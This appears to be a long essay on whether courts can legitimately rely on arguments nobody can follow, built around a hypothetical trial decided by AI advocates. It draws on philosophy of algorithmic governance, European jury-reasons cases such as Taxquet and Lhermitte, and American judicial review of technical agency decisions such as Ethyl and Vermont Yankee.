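People need to know how officials make decisions in order to check how they use their power, so officials owe explanations, mainly to the community and partly to the person who lost. An explanation has to be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen, but officials need not tailor it to every individual. They also don't have to explain each decision, as long as they could if asked, and explaining the system that produces the decisions may be enough.

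The Marsh trial would meet much of this standard. Anyone can find out who appointed the judge, what the parties were allowed to say and which standard of proof she applied. Her method takes one sentence to explain. But Lazar also wants explanations that show whether a decision was robust, meaning that slightly different inputs would not have reversed it. Nobody knows whether Marsh would still have won if Ostrey had used a slightly different version of the same advocate.

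A court could investigate this by running the contest twenty times. If Marsh's side won eleven times, taking the money would be hard to defend. If it won nineteen times, the public would know that the verdict was not a fluke, though a persuasive false argument might win as often.

Lazar considers the objection that a patient would rather have a treatment that works than one that doctors can explain. He replies that medicine has three features that most uses of power lack. Trials measure whether the treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and the doctor wants what the patient wants. Hidden-answer trials might provide a similar measurement in Marsh's case. But Ostrey was relying on a contest with an advocate whose purpose was to beat it, and testing would not give the two sides a common interest.

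### Published in full and still opaque

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that people worry too much about hiddenness, the covert collection and use of their data, and too little about opacity, when the basis for a decision is beyond human understanding. The litter constables were a case of hiddenness because they were secret, whereas Marsh's argument would be opaque even if the court put every step of it on its website. Danaher defines algocracy as a system of government in which algorithms organise the information and limit how people can take part, though human officials may all keep their jobs. He gives a trial as one example of where this could happen.

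He models his argument on Estlund's case against rule by those who know best. He argues that legitimate decision-making procedures must let people take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less able to do either, so it threatens legitimacy.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each new item wherever there is room on the shelves. Unrelated products end up side by side, and workers cannot find anything unless the software plots their route. They know the arrangement is meant to save space, but they can't follow it. He fears that public institutions could drift into the same condition by adopting a series of useful systems, each a little harder to follow than the last.

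Danaher says that citizens who know that a program picks out likely tax evaders also need to know how it does so. On his view, respect for citizens as moral equals requires that they be able to scrutinise the factors the system relies on, though not in every detail. Marsh's judgment would fail this test, because no one understands more than its outline.

He doubts that human review would solve the problem, because reviewers who could follow the system would be a new elite that everyone else deferred to, and sometimes nobody could follow it. He also doubts that giving each citizen an AI assistant to explain such decisions would solve it, because people would depend on whoever built the assistant. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen's account of chess teams made up of people and computers, in which top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine. A citizen could ask her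 assistant whether Marsh deserved to win, get a clear answer, and still be unable to judge for herself.

Danaher starts from the premise that legitimate procedures "must" allow comprehension, but later treats opacity as one drawback among others, which people should weigh against benefits such as catching tax evaders or reducing officials' bias. These positions are in tension, because if comprehension is strictly necessary, no benefit can make up for its absence. Treating opacity as a drawback seems more plausible. An opaque verdict can then be legitimate when the gains are large enough, but it is up to the verdict's defenders to show what the gains are. Marsh's judge had no idea how much more accurate her method was than simply applying the burden of proof.

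### What the losing side needs to know

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) focuses more on the person subject to the decision. It opens with Josef K. in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. He does not know the rules, so he cannot avoid punishment by changing his behavior, and he has no way to show that the court is mistaken. He lacks what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct to comply with them, and getting mistakes corrected.

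Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right protects an important interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden. She argues that a right to explanation meets these conditions in institutions that people cannot avoid and that have serious power over them. The European Union's data-protection law arguably contains a version of this right.

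She thinks people are owed two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, or for applying it in this case, which helps people contest a decision. A causal explanation gives the factors that generally lead to a good or bad result, which helps them plan. Neither has to describe the inner workings of a decision.

The Australian government used a program that spread welfare claimants' yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would seem to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, and might be told to repay benefits she was entitled to. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could spot the mistake without knowing how the program had produced their own repayment letter.

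Marsh's judgment helps Ostrey far less. The company learns that it owes two million, but not whether it should remove the coating, seal it or slow down the fans. Tenants with a similar unit cannot tell whether they are in danger. If Ostrey appeals, it won't know which of the 4,200 steps to challenge.

Vredenburgh accepts that many people cannot use even a general explanation without help, so she would give them free experts and advocates. She quotes an Indiana state senator's complaint about the automation of welfare claims. Claimants received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate", and no longer had a caseworker to call and ask which signature was missing. A free expert could have solved that problem, but no human expert could explain Marsh's argument to Ostrey.

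When the stakes are high and a decision imposes harm, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people no opportunity to learn how to comply. This rule would protect Ostrey's chief engineer if prosecutors relied on an argument like Marsh's to convict her, because the engineer could hardly have known in advance what to do differently. It is less clear that the rule protects a company from paying damages. It also does little for Marsh if the judge rejects her claim, since anyone can understand the explanation that she did not prove her case.

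### What a judgment could still offer the public

The explanations Vredenburgh wants are less demanding than a public justification, which must give sufficient reasons that all citizens should find reasonable. So it matters what reasons a court could still give for a verdict that rests on an uncheckable argument.

A reason is shareable if reasonable citizens can accept that it is the right kind of consideration. "The coating scarred her lungs" is shareable, because people of every religion can accept that a company should pay for injuries it causes. "God revealed to me that Ostrey is guilty" is not shareable, though anyone can understand it. A reason is accessible if citizens can also examine the evidence and judge for themselves whether the reason is true and how much it supports the verdict. A court can also offer reasons for trusting its procedure, such as that judges using this method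 picked the right side in 97 of 100 trials with hidden answers. That record is evidence that the verdict is probably right, but it doesn't explain the medical evidence in the case.

An uncheckable argument cannot give the public accessible reasons for the finding itself. If a judge with a laboratory and her own experts cannot test the argument, a newspaper reader can't either. Such an argument can always supply shareable reasons, but these do little to support the finding, because a false argument that the coating caused the disease would appeal to the same consideration as a true one. Reasons for trusting the procedure can still be accessible if the test results are public. Marsh's judge offered a reason of this sort, the silence of Ostrey's advocate, but had no test results to back it.

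Danaher argues that a good record would not be enough to make a system legitimate, because citizens must be able to engage with the factors that make it work. Lazar takes a position in between. He allows that explaining a whole system can satisfy the publicity requirement, but he thinks a community governs itself less fully when it cannot see and endorse the reasons its officials act on. He compares such a community to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. She is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

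This comparison is weaker if the method has a tested record. A sailor who relies on a weather forecast she could not have produced does not succeed by chance, as the horoscope reader does. She still chooses where to sail, and few people would say the forecaster controls her life. Likewise, if the argument nobody can follow settles only how the lungs became scarred, citizens can still decide what counts as an injury, who should bear the risk of a new product and how much proof a claimant needs.

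Value judgments may be hard to separate from technical reasoning. Lazar warns that the designers of computational systems make countless subtle value judgments that people miss when they look only at the output. Step 1,850 of Marsh's argument might count a tenant as injured if she has lost 5% of her lung capacity, and a judge who cannot follow the steps cannot be sure that none of them contains a value judgment like this. But a layperson can assess such a step once Ostrey's advocate points it out. A court could therefore require both advocates to list every value judgment in their arguments, and decide those questions itself in an opinion that would count as public reason in Rawls's sense.

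### Whether the public has to be able to tell

All these writers assume that people should be able to recognise legitimate power when they are subject to it. Brinkmann denies this. He calls a value transparent if any observer with average mental capacities can feasibly find out whether something has it, and argues that legitimacy is not transparent.

He first argues that extreme injustice makes the use of power illegitimate, unless the injustice is needed to prevent something worse. Ordinary people sometimes cannot detect extreme injustice, so they sometimes cannot detect illegitimacy. He imagines the case of Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at an elite college. Smith's tutors are harder on him than on others and help him less, and his classmates belittle him until he drops out. The dean sees only tough teaching and some banter, and even Smith concludes that he wasn't good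 enough. On a larger scale, most past societies rested on injustices, such as slavery, that some of their members could not recognise.

Brinkmann also argues that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticise the existing order, which they could not do if nothing counted as illegitimate until people raised in that order could see that it was.

The philosopher Fabienne Peter defends the opposite view. She argues that the main function of legitimacy is to settle what people should do, and that a standard nobody can apply cannot do this. Brinkmann replies that legitimacy can have several functions, just as university grades both record how good an essay was and guide the student who wrote it.

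If he is right, Ostrey cannot defeat the verdict just by pointing out that nobody can confirm it is legitimate. His argument also casts doubt on Lazar's claim that people are treated equally only if they can recognise it. Suppose Smith's tutors had marked him fairly and then lost his essays. He could not tell whether they had treated him as an equal, but it seems that they had. He would lack assurance of equal treatment, which is worth having but is different from equal treatment itself.

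This helps the Marsh judge only a little, though. The examples mostly show that power can be worse than it looks, which is a reason to be more suspicious of courts whose workings nobody can see. In each example, someone could also find out the truth, such as a statistician who compared students' marks or a later historian, but nobody could do this for Marsh's lungs.

A true account of legitimacy may also be a poor rule for courts. Jurors may never learn whether a defendant is guilty, but they can follow a rule not to convict unless they are sure. A legislature could likewise forbid judges to rely on arguments they cannot test, even if some of the verdicts this prevented would have been legitimate. Brinkmann grants that transparency might be valuable when weighed against other concerns. He finds it at least troubling that a state might conscript a man to fight in a just war and keep its justification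 secret.

### Whether opacity is itself the wrong

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, accepts that opacity can undermine legitimacy but thinks Danaher oversimplifies how. Volkov argues that opacity does so only because it leads to further wrongs, in which governments violate the public's rights or their own obligations. He adds that algorithms do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards people apply to human rulers apply to them with less force. He concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a new argument, not that such rule is legitimate.

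The point about algorithms does not help Marsh's judge, who is a human official with all the usual duties. But if opacity does harm only through its consequences, a court might be able to prevent those consequences without understanding the argument. The law could let Ostrey reopen the case if a laboratory later cleared the coating. The court could use part of the award to find out which component was dangerous, so that Ostrey could fix it. It could also publish the results of hidden-answer trials every year, so that voters could abolish the method if it did badly. These measures would meet much of what Vredenburgh asks for, but they would not answer Ostrey's complaint that nobody weighed its three hundred objections. That complaint is the strongest reason to think that opacity is sometimes a wrong in itself.

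### Judgments that few people can follow today

Most citizens could not follow a judgment about the tax treatment of a currency swap or the validity of a patent on an antibody. If courts were legitimate only when ordinary people understood their reasoning, much of their work would already be illegitimate, and hardly anyone believes that. Danaher answers that deferring to experts is a compromise people have got used to and should overcome if they can. He may be right, but he concedes that courts can be legitimate enough without meeting his standard.

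A better answer is that the public has access to these judgments through other people. A taxpayer who cannot follow the ruling on swaps can ask an accountant. Law professors will criticise the ruling in journals, and companies that stand to lose by it will pay lawyers to look for mistakes. She doesn't have to understand it herself if she knows that many people do, and that some of them would be glad to expose an error. This gives her a reason to trust the procedure that she can assess herself, since she can see whether critics are free to speak and whether courts ever change course in response.

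Perhaps only 500 people in a country can follow the patent judgment. That makes the court harder to supervise than if five million could, but those 500 can still warn the public about a bad judgment. Nobody can follow Marsh's argument, so nobody can give that warning. Rival AI systems might do some of this work. If ten systems from different developers reviewed the argument and two objected, the public would at least learn that there was something to dispute, but no person could tell them whether the two were right.

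## Jury verdicts without reasons, and the duty to explain after Taxquet v Belgium

An English jury can convict someone of murder without ever explaining why, whereas Marsh's judge wrote down her reasons for finding against Ostrey. If the jury's verdict is legitimate, perhaps the law already allows courts to decide without giving reasons, and Ostrey has little to complain about.

### Why English juries give no reasons

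Lord Devlin, an English judge, called the jury "the oracle deprived of the right of being ambiguous". *Embedding Explained Jury Verdicts in the English Criminal Trial* (Coen and Doak, 2017) quotes him but finds no single origin for the rule that juries give no reasons. Early jurors knew the facts of the case and could gather evidence, which gave their verdicts authority. Some people also thought it improper to ask for reasons because they believed God inspired the verdict. Neither reason for accepting unexplained verdicts helps today, when courts want jurors who know nothing about the case beforehand.

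Modern defences of unreasoned verdicts mostly concern secrecy. Jurors speak more candidly if nobody will repeat what they say. Secrecy also protects them afterwards from pressure to explain their decision, as Lord Justice Atkin said in *Ellis v Deheer* (1922). It is now a crime in England to disclose what jurors said or how they voted. Another argument is finality, since a losing party who knew the jurors' reasons would look for a bad one and try to reopen the case. Coen and Doak find this argument more dubious. It would seem to apply to judges too, yet they publish their reasons and their judgments still become final.

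Some people value unexplained verdicts because they let jurors acquit a defendant who is plainly guilty under the law. Coen and Doak regard such acquittals as illegitimate. Others doubt that jurors could explain their verdicts. In *R v Larkin* (1943), the trial judge asked the foreman on what basis the jury had convicted the defendant of manslaughter. The Court of Appeal disapproved, and Mr Justice Humphreys said nobody had ever suggested that jurors could give a logical explanation "at a moment's notice".

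English juries have sometimes explained their verdicts. Until the eighteenth century, judges who disliked a verdict might ask the jurors for their reasons and then send them back to reconsider. Later juries could add a comment called a rider. When a jury convicted the Earl of Hardwicke of supplying cocaine to an undercover reporter, it told the judge that it would have acquitted him if the law had allowed, and the judge suspended his two-year sentence. Judges may still ask a jury for the basis of a manslaughter verdict, because the sentence can depend on it.

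### Four questions about Richard Taxquet

*Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, is the leading case on whether a jury that gives no reasons can provide a fair trial. Richard Taxquet stood trial in Liège with seven others for the premeditated murder of an honorary minister in 1991 and the attempted murder of the minister's partner. The trial lasted more than two months. Belgian law then required the foreman to read the jurors an instruction, which also hung on the wall in large type, saying that they did not have to account for how they reached their conviction. The instruction ended with the question "Are you inwardly convinced?"

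The presiding judge put thirty-two questions to the jury, and four of them concerned Taxquet. The first was whether he was guilty of the killing as a principal or joint principal. A "yes" could mean that he had carried it out, had given help without which it could not have happened, or had incited someone else to do it through gifts, threats, speeches or printed matter. The second was whether the killing was premeditated, and the other two were the same questions about the attack on the partner. The jurors answered "yes" to all four, and the court sentenced him to twenty years.

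Taxquet denied any involvement. He could not tell from these answers whether the jurors thought he had killed the minister himself or paid someone else to do it. He also could not tell what they thought of an anonymous informer who had told the police that Taxquet helped plan the murder. The court never heard from the informer, who was repeating what someone else had told him.

In the first *Taxquet v. Belgium* ruling (2009), a seven-judge Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Taxquet had not had a fair trial, because the jury's "laconic answers to vague and general questions" left him unable to understand the decision and therefore to accept it. The judges wanted courts to give precise reasons for each answer, both for the accused and for the public in whose name juries decide. They added that Belgium's Court of Cassation, which reviews only points of law, could not look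 for gaps or contradictions in reasoning it had never seen.

The ruling alarmed countries with juries. Solicitors Journal's *Quixotic endeavours* described it as a greater threat to jury trial in England than anything from Parliament. Belgium took the case to the Grand Chamber, where seventeen judges hear the most important cases, and the British, Irish and French governments intervened. The Irish government argued that the secrecy of jury deliberations and the absence of reasons belong together, and asked how a system centuries older than the European Convention on Human Rights could breach it.

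In 2010 the Grand Chamber also found for Taxquet, unanimously, but on a narrower ground. It held that the Convention does not require jurors to give reasons, but that the accused, "and indeed the public, must be able to understand the verdict", since this protects people against arbitrary decisions. When a jury gives no reasons, a court must ask whether other safeguards let the accused understand the verdict, such as directions from the presiding judge on the law or the evidence, and precise questions to the jury that give the verdict a framework. The Grand Chamber also said courts should consider what appeals the accused could bring.

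The European Court of Human Rights contrasted Taxquet's trial with that of Maurice Papon in France, where the jury had answered 768 questions. In Liège the questions were the same for all eight defendants and mentioned no specific circumstances. The indictment did not specify which evidence the prosecution could use against Taxquet, and there was no ordinary appeal. The European Court awarded him €4,000, and a Belgian law of 2007 allowed him to ask for his trial to be reopened.

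In an abstract reproduced in ECHR Blog's *Article 6 and Reasoned Verdicts* (2011), the British legal scholar Paul Roberts describes the 2010 judgment as orthodox on its face, because it accepts the traditional jury in principle. But he thinks it contains remarks that could threaten the common-law jury in the long run. The requirement that the public understand the verdict is an obvious example. If a court took it literally, few English verdicts would be safe, because the public usually learns only that the jury was sure. Coen (2014) argued in *With Cat-Like Tread* that the Convention had so far had little effect on the criminal jury.

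### What divided the judges in Lhermitte

In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights considered how far the accused was entitled to understand the verdict. Geneviève Lhermitte had killed her five children in 2007 and tried to kill herself. She admitted the killings, so the main dispute was whether she had been able to control her actions. Three psychiatrists reported before the trial that her condition had profoundly impaired her judgment without destroying it. During the trial, her own psychiatrist produced two letters she had sent him in the weeks before the killings. The three experts examined her again, changed their minds, and unanimously concluded that she had not been able to control her actions.

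The jury still found her guilty and gave no reasons. The judges and jurors then together sentenced her to life imprisonment. In their written grounds, they mentioned her resolve and said that she had acted in cold blood. The Court of Cassation treated these remarks as explaining why the jury had held her responsible.

Ten judges of the Grand Chamber found the trial fair and seven dissented. Both groups accepted the *Taxquet* test but disagreed about what Lhermitte had to be able to understand. The majority reasoned that by answering "yes" to the question about guilt, the jurors necessarily found her responsible for her actions. The hearing had concentrated on this issue, and her lawyer had not objected to the questions. The experts had described their answers as informed opinion, not "absolute scientific truth". The majority concluded that she could see what the jury had decided and that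 the grounds for the sentence helped her see why.

The dissenters thought she was entitled to know why the jurors had rejected a unanimous expert opinion. She could not find the reason in the indictment, because prosecutors had written it before the experts changed their minds. The Belgian government suggested it was "not hard to imagine" that the first report had already convinced the jurors. The dissenters replied that imagining a reason is almost the opposite of stating one, and that if the government was right, the jurors had ignored a crucial piece of evidence.

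The majority and the dissenters also disagreed about who may supply the reasons. The majority accepted the grounds for the sentence as an explanation of the verdict because the jurors had helped to decide the sentence and the judges had sat through the whole trial. The dissenters objected that sentencing was a separate question and that people who had not attended the deliberations on guilt could not explain the verdict. They added that the Court of Cassation could not explain a lower court's reasoning where that reasoning "simply does not exist".

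The dissenters had the stronger argument. Evidence of "cold blood" does not rebut the experts' final report, which said that Lhermitte had lost reflective awareness while keeping what they called operational thought. On that account, someone could act with apparent determination and still not be in control. The majority can fairly say that jurors might sensibly distrust experts who reverse themselves within days, but nobody knows whether that was the jury's reason. The majority in effect accepted a verdict for which there could be a good reason, while the dissenters wanted the jury's actual reason.

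### What Belgium and France changed

Belgian courts and legislators began requiring reasons for assize verdicts before the Grand Chamber ruled. From May 2009 the Court of Cassation quashed several verdicts because they gave no reasons, and an Act passed that December required assize courts to state the main ones. After the verdict, the judges joined the jurors and helped them write up the reasons, which did not have to answer every argument. The Act also replaced the question about inner conviction with an instruction to convict only if guilt was clear beyond reasonable doubt.

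Judge Jebens, who agreed with the 2010 judgment, questioned whether reasons written with judges who had not heard the jurors' discussion would reflect what the jurors thought, or tell the accused any more than a verdict without reasons would. Belgium partly addressed this concern in 2016 by letting the judges deliberate with the jurors on guilt, though only the jurors vote.

In France, where judges and jurors already deliberated together, a 2011 law requires one of the judges to write a statement of reasons after a conviction. The statement lists the main evidence that persuaded the court on each charge. In 2015, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a single page of bullet points could be enough.

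Spain requires more of its jurors, whose verdict lists the facts they found proved and not proved and briefly gives the evidence and reasons for those findings. The record does not reveal who said what. The Spanish rule suggests that jurors can argue candidly in private and still agree on a short public statement. Coen and Doak propose a similar system for England, in which a trained layperson would chair the discussion and write the explanation. They prefer a layperson because they fear that professional judges in the jury room would dominate the discussion.

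### Unstated reasons and missing reasons

These reforms assume that jurors have reasons to write down. The defences of secrecy assume this too. Candour matters because jurors are exchanging reasons, and protection matters because someone might try to force jurors to reveal them. If one of the Liège jurors had talked, he might have said that he believed a co-defendant and thought Taxquet was lying. Taxquet had heard the same witnesses and would have understood this, even if he thought it was wrong.

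English appeal courts make the same assumption. Coen and Doak explain that when a jury's verdicts seem perverse or inconsistent, the Court of Appeal cannot interfere if it can "postulate a rational line of reasoning" to support them. One appeal judge admitted that this often involves something like speculation, although the judges are speculating about evidence they understand.

Marsh's judge has told Ostrey everything she could. Even if someone questioned her for a week, she could add nothing about why the particles scar lungs. A jury that gives no reasons still has reasoning it has not disclosed, whereas the judge has disclosed all of hers. The acceptance of such juries therefore does little to show that her verdict is legitimate.

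Admittedly, some juries have no good reasons either. In 2013 a London jury that had failed to agree on a verdict sent the judge a list of questions, which he said showed "absolutely fundamental deficits in understanding". He discharged the jurors, and a second jury tried the case. Courts presume that jurors understood the evidence, but they sometimes abandon that presumption when they learn otherwise. In Marsh's case, the judge herself said she had not understood.

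A harder objection is that some good reasons are difficult to put into words. A juror may be sure that a witness lied without being able to explain how they can tell, and the Belgian instruction required only that sort of conviction. Twelve jurors may also vote to convict for twelve different reasons, so that the jury has no single reason to give.

But other people can often assess a jury's verdict even when the jurors cannot explain it. The judge, lawyers and police officers in the case heard the same witness and can form their own view of him. Zander's *What the Crown Court Study tells as to Whether Trial by Jury* describes research that drew on such views, using questionnaires that asked judges, lawyers, police and jurors to assess the process in some 3,000 English cases, including more than 800 trials. Such a survey could not show whether Marsh deserved to win, because no participant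 could follow the argument.

Under the Strasbourg rules, judges who sit alone must give reasons, which the 2010 judgment describes as showing the parties that the court has heard them. The decision must make clear that the court addressed the essential issues. The judge in Marsh explained more than a jury would have, but her judgment may still fail this test, because the essential issue was whether the coating caused the disease and she discussed only which advocate had stopped answering. A jury would have announced a verdict for Marsh, and everyone would have presumed that it had some grasp of the medical evidence, so the same failure to understand would have been harder to notice.

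### Whether the other safeguards could make up for it

The Grand Chamber accepted that a judge's directions, precise questions to the jury and the possibility of appeal may make up for the absence of reasons for a jury's verdict, so a court might try to rely on them in a case like Marsh's.

English judges now often give jurors a written "route to verdict", a series of questions leading to the possible verdicts. Of jurors surveyed in 2012 and 2013, 70% had received written directions, and all of those found them helpful. Coen and Doak accept that such aids help jurors decide but object to treating the aids as explanations, because a direction shows how jurors should reason, not how they did. Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury* raises the opposite worry, that on this view jury trial is fair only because of the judge's summing-up.

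Directions would be weaker still in a case like Marsh's, since a judge cannot sum up an argument she does not follow. She could tell jurors not to be impressed by its length or the advocate's fluency, but she could not point to the three steps it depends on, as she could with a chain of witnesses.

Precise questions help when the people answering them can tell a true answer from a false one. The court could ask about each of the 4,200 steps, which would be more than five times as many questions as in the Papon trial, but Ostrey would learn nothing from 4,200 answers of "yes". A few plain questions might be more useful. The court could ask whether Marsh had lived with the ventilation unit for long enough, whether a laboratory had found the compound in her tissue, and whether the tribunal would have found for her without the argument it could not follow. From an honest answer to the last question,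 Ostrey and the public would learn how much the verdict depended on trust.

An appeal can supply reasons if the second court rehears the evidence and explains its own decision. But no appeal court could follow Marsh's argument either, so Ostrey would still have no explanation of the disease.

Belgian law on anonymous witnesses suggests a different safeguard. The defence cannot fully test what these witnesses say because the court keeps their identity secret, so jurors may rely on their statements only if other evidence supports them. In one murder case, such a witness had contradicted the defendant's account, and the jury convicted him. The Court of Cassation quashed the verdict in June 2009, partly because the jury's bare answers did not show whether the jurors had followed this rule.

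A court could treat an argument that nobody can check in the same way. At the jury trial of Ostrey's chief engineer, the judge could direct the jurors not to convict her on the advocate's argument alone, and to look for support in evidence they understood, such as a laboratory test or an internal memo about the coating. Unlike most directions, this one could be given by a judge who did not understand the argument. But if the jurors said only "guilty", they could have relied entirely on the argument, and no appeal court would find out. A verdict without reasons would therefore be riskier here than in an ordinary trial. A short statement of the evidence that persuaded the jurors, like the one French courts now write, would give the engineer's lawyers something to appeal against.

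## How judges review technical decisions they cannot fully follow

If Ostrey's chief engineer appealed, she would be asking judges to assess reasoning about particles and lungs, subjects they had never studied. American appeal courts have done similar work on a large scale since about 1970, when Congress gave a new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wide powers over polluters, and both industry and campaigners began to challenge its decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges must strike down an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or capricious, and otherwise they mostly leave it alone. But a judge who knows no chemistry may find it hard to tell an arbitrary decision about chemistry from a sound one.

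### Lead in petrol

Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 because it allowed more efficient engines, and by the mid-1970s about 90% of American petrol contained it. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict any additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon after five years. Ethyl, which made lead additives, sued along with other manufacturers and refiners. All nine judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, settled the dispute in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

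The companies accepted that lead is poisonous in large amounts, that people can absorb it from the air, and that cars produced about nine-tenths of the lead in the air. They denied that anyone had shown this lead to be harmful. People also take in lead from food, and small children swallow flakes of old paint. Once lead is in the blood, it makes no difference where it came from, so nobody could point to a patient poisoned by petrol alone. The court thought it pointless to ask what car emissions did by themselves, and compared this to asking what harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has swallowed a whole bottle.

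The evidence was indirect. In one experiment, volunteer prisoners spent 23 hours a day breathing air with about twice as much lead as the worst city air. After 18 weeks, their average blood lead had risen from about 20 to 37 micrograms per 100 grams, while a control group's had hardly changed. The EPA treated 40 as the warning level, and the companies objected that even these men had not reached it. The court replied that the companies were in effect complaining that the researchers had stopped before poisoning anyone.

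Another study found that women living 3.7 metres from a busy road had more lead in their blood than women living 38 metres away. In a second neighbourhood, the researchers compared women living 33.5 and 457 metres from a road and found no real difference. The companies said this undermined the first result. But lead in the air fell by more than 60% within about 30 metres of the road, so both groups in the second neighbourhood lived too far away for a difference to show.

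Judge Skelly Wright, who wrote for the majority, said that the record of over 10,000 pages contained support for almost any conclusion. He might equally have upheld a decision to leave lead alone. In his view, judges must study the evidence, more closely the more technical it is, but only to check whether the agency considered the relevant factors and had a rational basis for its choice. They must leave the technical judgment to the agency, because they are not chemists or statisticians.

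The vote was five to four. The dissenters thought the evidence was too thin and the EPA's logic had gaps. They also pointed out that other government departments had criticised its case. An assistant secretary for health, for example, had written that there was no firm evidence tracing lead poisoning to petrol.

### Bazelon's case for policing the process

Chief Judge David Bazelon voted with the majority but thought judges should not weigh studies of blood lead at all. He wrote that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges is dangerously unreliable", because judges with opposing views will each produce plausible but simplistic assessments of the data. The history of the case supports him. A three-judge panel had struck down the rules two to one before the full court narrowly upheld them. The dissenters had some procedural complaints, but they said the disagreement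 over the legal standard had become a matter of wording, so much of the remaining disagreement was about what the studies showed. If judges could reliably assess such evidence by reading it closely, they would probably have agreed more.

Bazelon's alternative was for courts to make sure that agencies expose their reasoning to people who can criticise it. In *Coping With Technology Through the Legal Process* (1977), he says that an agency should gather all the relevant information, let the people affected take part, and say where experts disagree and where the data are poor. It should also try to separate its findings of fact from its value judgments, so that scientists in universities, industry and government can attack the findings and anyone can attack the values.

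He gives the example of William Coleman, the transport secretary who allowed Concorde to land in New York and Washington. After public hearings, Coleman published a long document that admitted where the evidence was shaky. In it he estimated that the flights might add about 200 cases of skin cancer to the roughly 250,000 that Americans already had each year, and said that the benefits were worth it. People who disagreed with him could therefore see the grounds for his decision.

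Bazelon opposed teaching judges science, because it would encourage them to "wade in, where previously they would have feared to tread". He also opposed giving them scientific advisers, who might become the real judges. He thought it dangerous for one expert with one point of view to have special access to a judge, and the same objection applies to the scientific adjuncts that Dillon proposes for every technical trial.

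He was more sympathetic to a proposed "Science Court", in which scientists would hear rival experts and rule on the facts, leaving the policy to politicians. But he doubted that anyone could settle some of the factual disputes. Experts disagreed about how likely a catastrophic nuclear accident was, and nobody could build 1,000 reactors and watch them for 10,000 years to find out. On such questions, he feared, a Science Court would do little more than endorse the majority view and discourage dissent.

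Bazelon admits that nobody can be sure an open process produces better decisions, but he believes it does in the long run. He thinks openness is the best way to make decision-makers face what they don't know. In his *Ethyl* opinion, he also accepted that courts may sometimes find a scientific decision irrational.

### Leventhal's case for learning enough

Judge Harold Leventhal thought this concession undermined Bazelon's position. If Bazelon accepted some review of the substance, Leventhal could not see what they disagreed about. If Bazelon meant that judges should give up whenever a subject was beyond them, Leventhal thought the law did not allow it. Courts have accepted Congress's very broad grants of power to agencies because judges can check that the agencies use that power rationally and within the limits Congress set. A judge who declines to look at the hard cases removes that check.

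Leventhal thought a judge reviewing an agency needs only enough technical background to tell whether the agency reasoned its way to its decision, since she need not decide who is right. A patent case requires more, because a judge who knows nothing about the patented device has to learn about it before deciding whether the patent is valid. He agreed with Bazelon that the panel had gone wrong in *Ethyl*, but he blamed its misunderstanding of its role, not its ignorance of science. Congress could create specialist courts if it came to think that generalist judges could not cope. Until then, he preferred "no judicial review at all" to "a charade" in which judges appear to confirm a decision they have not really examined.

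His strongest point is that judges have to examine the agency's reasoning even to tell whether a challenge needs an answer. Bazelon wanted courts to check that an agency had considered all the relevant information, but a judge who knows nothing about lead can't tell what is relevant. For example, the EPA discounted a study of London taxi drivers partly because the researchers had never measured how much lead was in the air the drivers breathed. A judge has to follow that criticism to know whether the agency dealt with the study or merely mentioned it.

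Leventhal's method works well when someone can explain the decisive point in a paragraph, as with the women living near the roads. He assumed this was usually possible. Bazelon did not trust judges to know when they had understood, and two decades later Brewer raised similar doubts about non-expert judges and jurors.

### What the Supreme Court allowed

A lecture published by the D.C. Bar, a lawyers' association, calls this the debate of the decade. The Supreme Court soon ruled out the most ambitious part of Bazelon's approach. The Atomic Energy Commission had made a rule on how to count the environmental effects of nuclear waste when deciding whether to license a nuclear power station. It had used every procedure the 1946 Act required, and more. The D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Bazelon, still threw out the rule because it thought the procedures inadequate. In a related case, about a permit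 to build two reactors, the court held that a committee of nuclear experts should have been required to make its report clear enough for a layman to understand.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed both decisions without dissent in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978). It held that courts may not usually make agencies follow procedures beyond those Congress set, and that nothing in the statutes justified sending the experts' report back. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a comment written soon afterwards, notes that the justices accused the lower court of "judicial intervention run riot". But they also told it to consider whether the record supported the waste rule, so judges would still have to look at the substance.

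Two decisions in June 1983 indicated how hard judges should look at an agency's technical reasoning. In one, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a federal agency had dropped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected carmakers to choose belts that passengers could detach. The Supreme Court set this decision aside, mainly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, an omission the justices could notice without understanding crash tests.

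In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC*, the nuclear waste rule came back to the Supreme Court. The government had assumed, for licensing purposes, that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. The D.C. Circuit had again rejected the rule, and the Supreme Court again reversed that decision, saying that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. Judges can see that an agency failed to consider airbags, but they cannot work out by reading how a burial site will behave over thousands of years.

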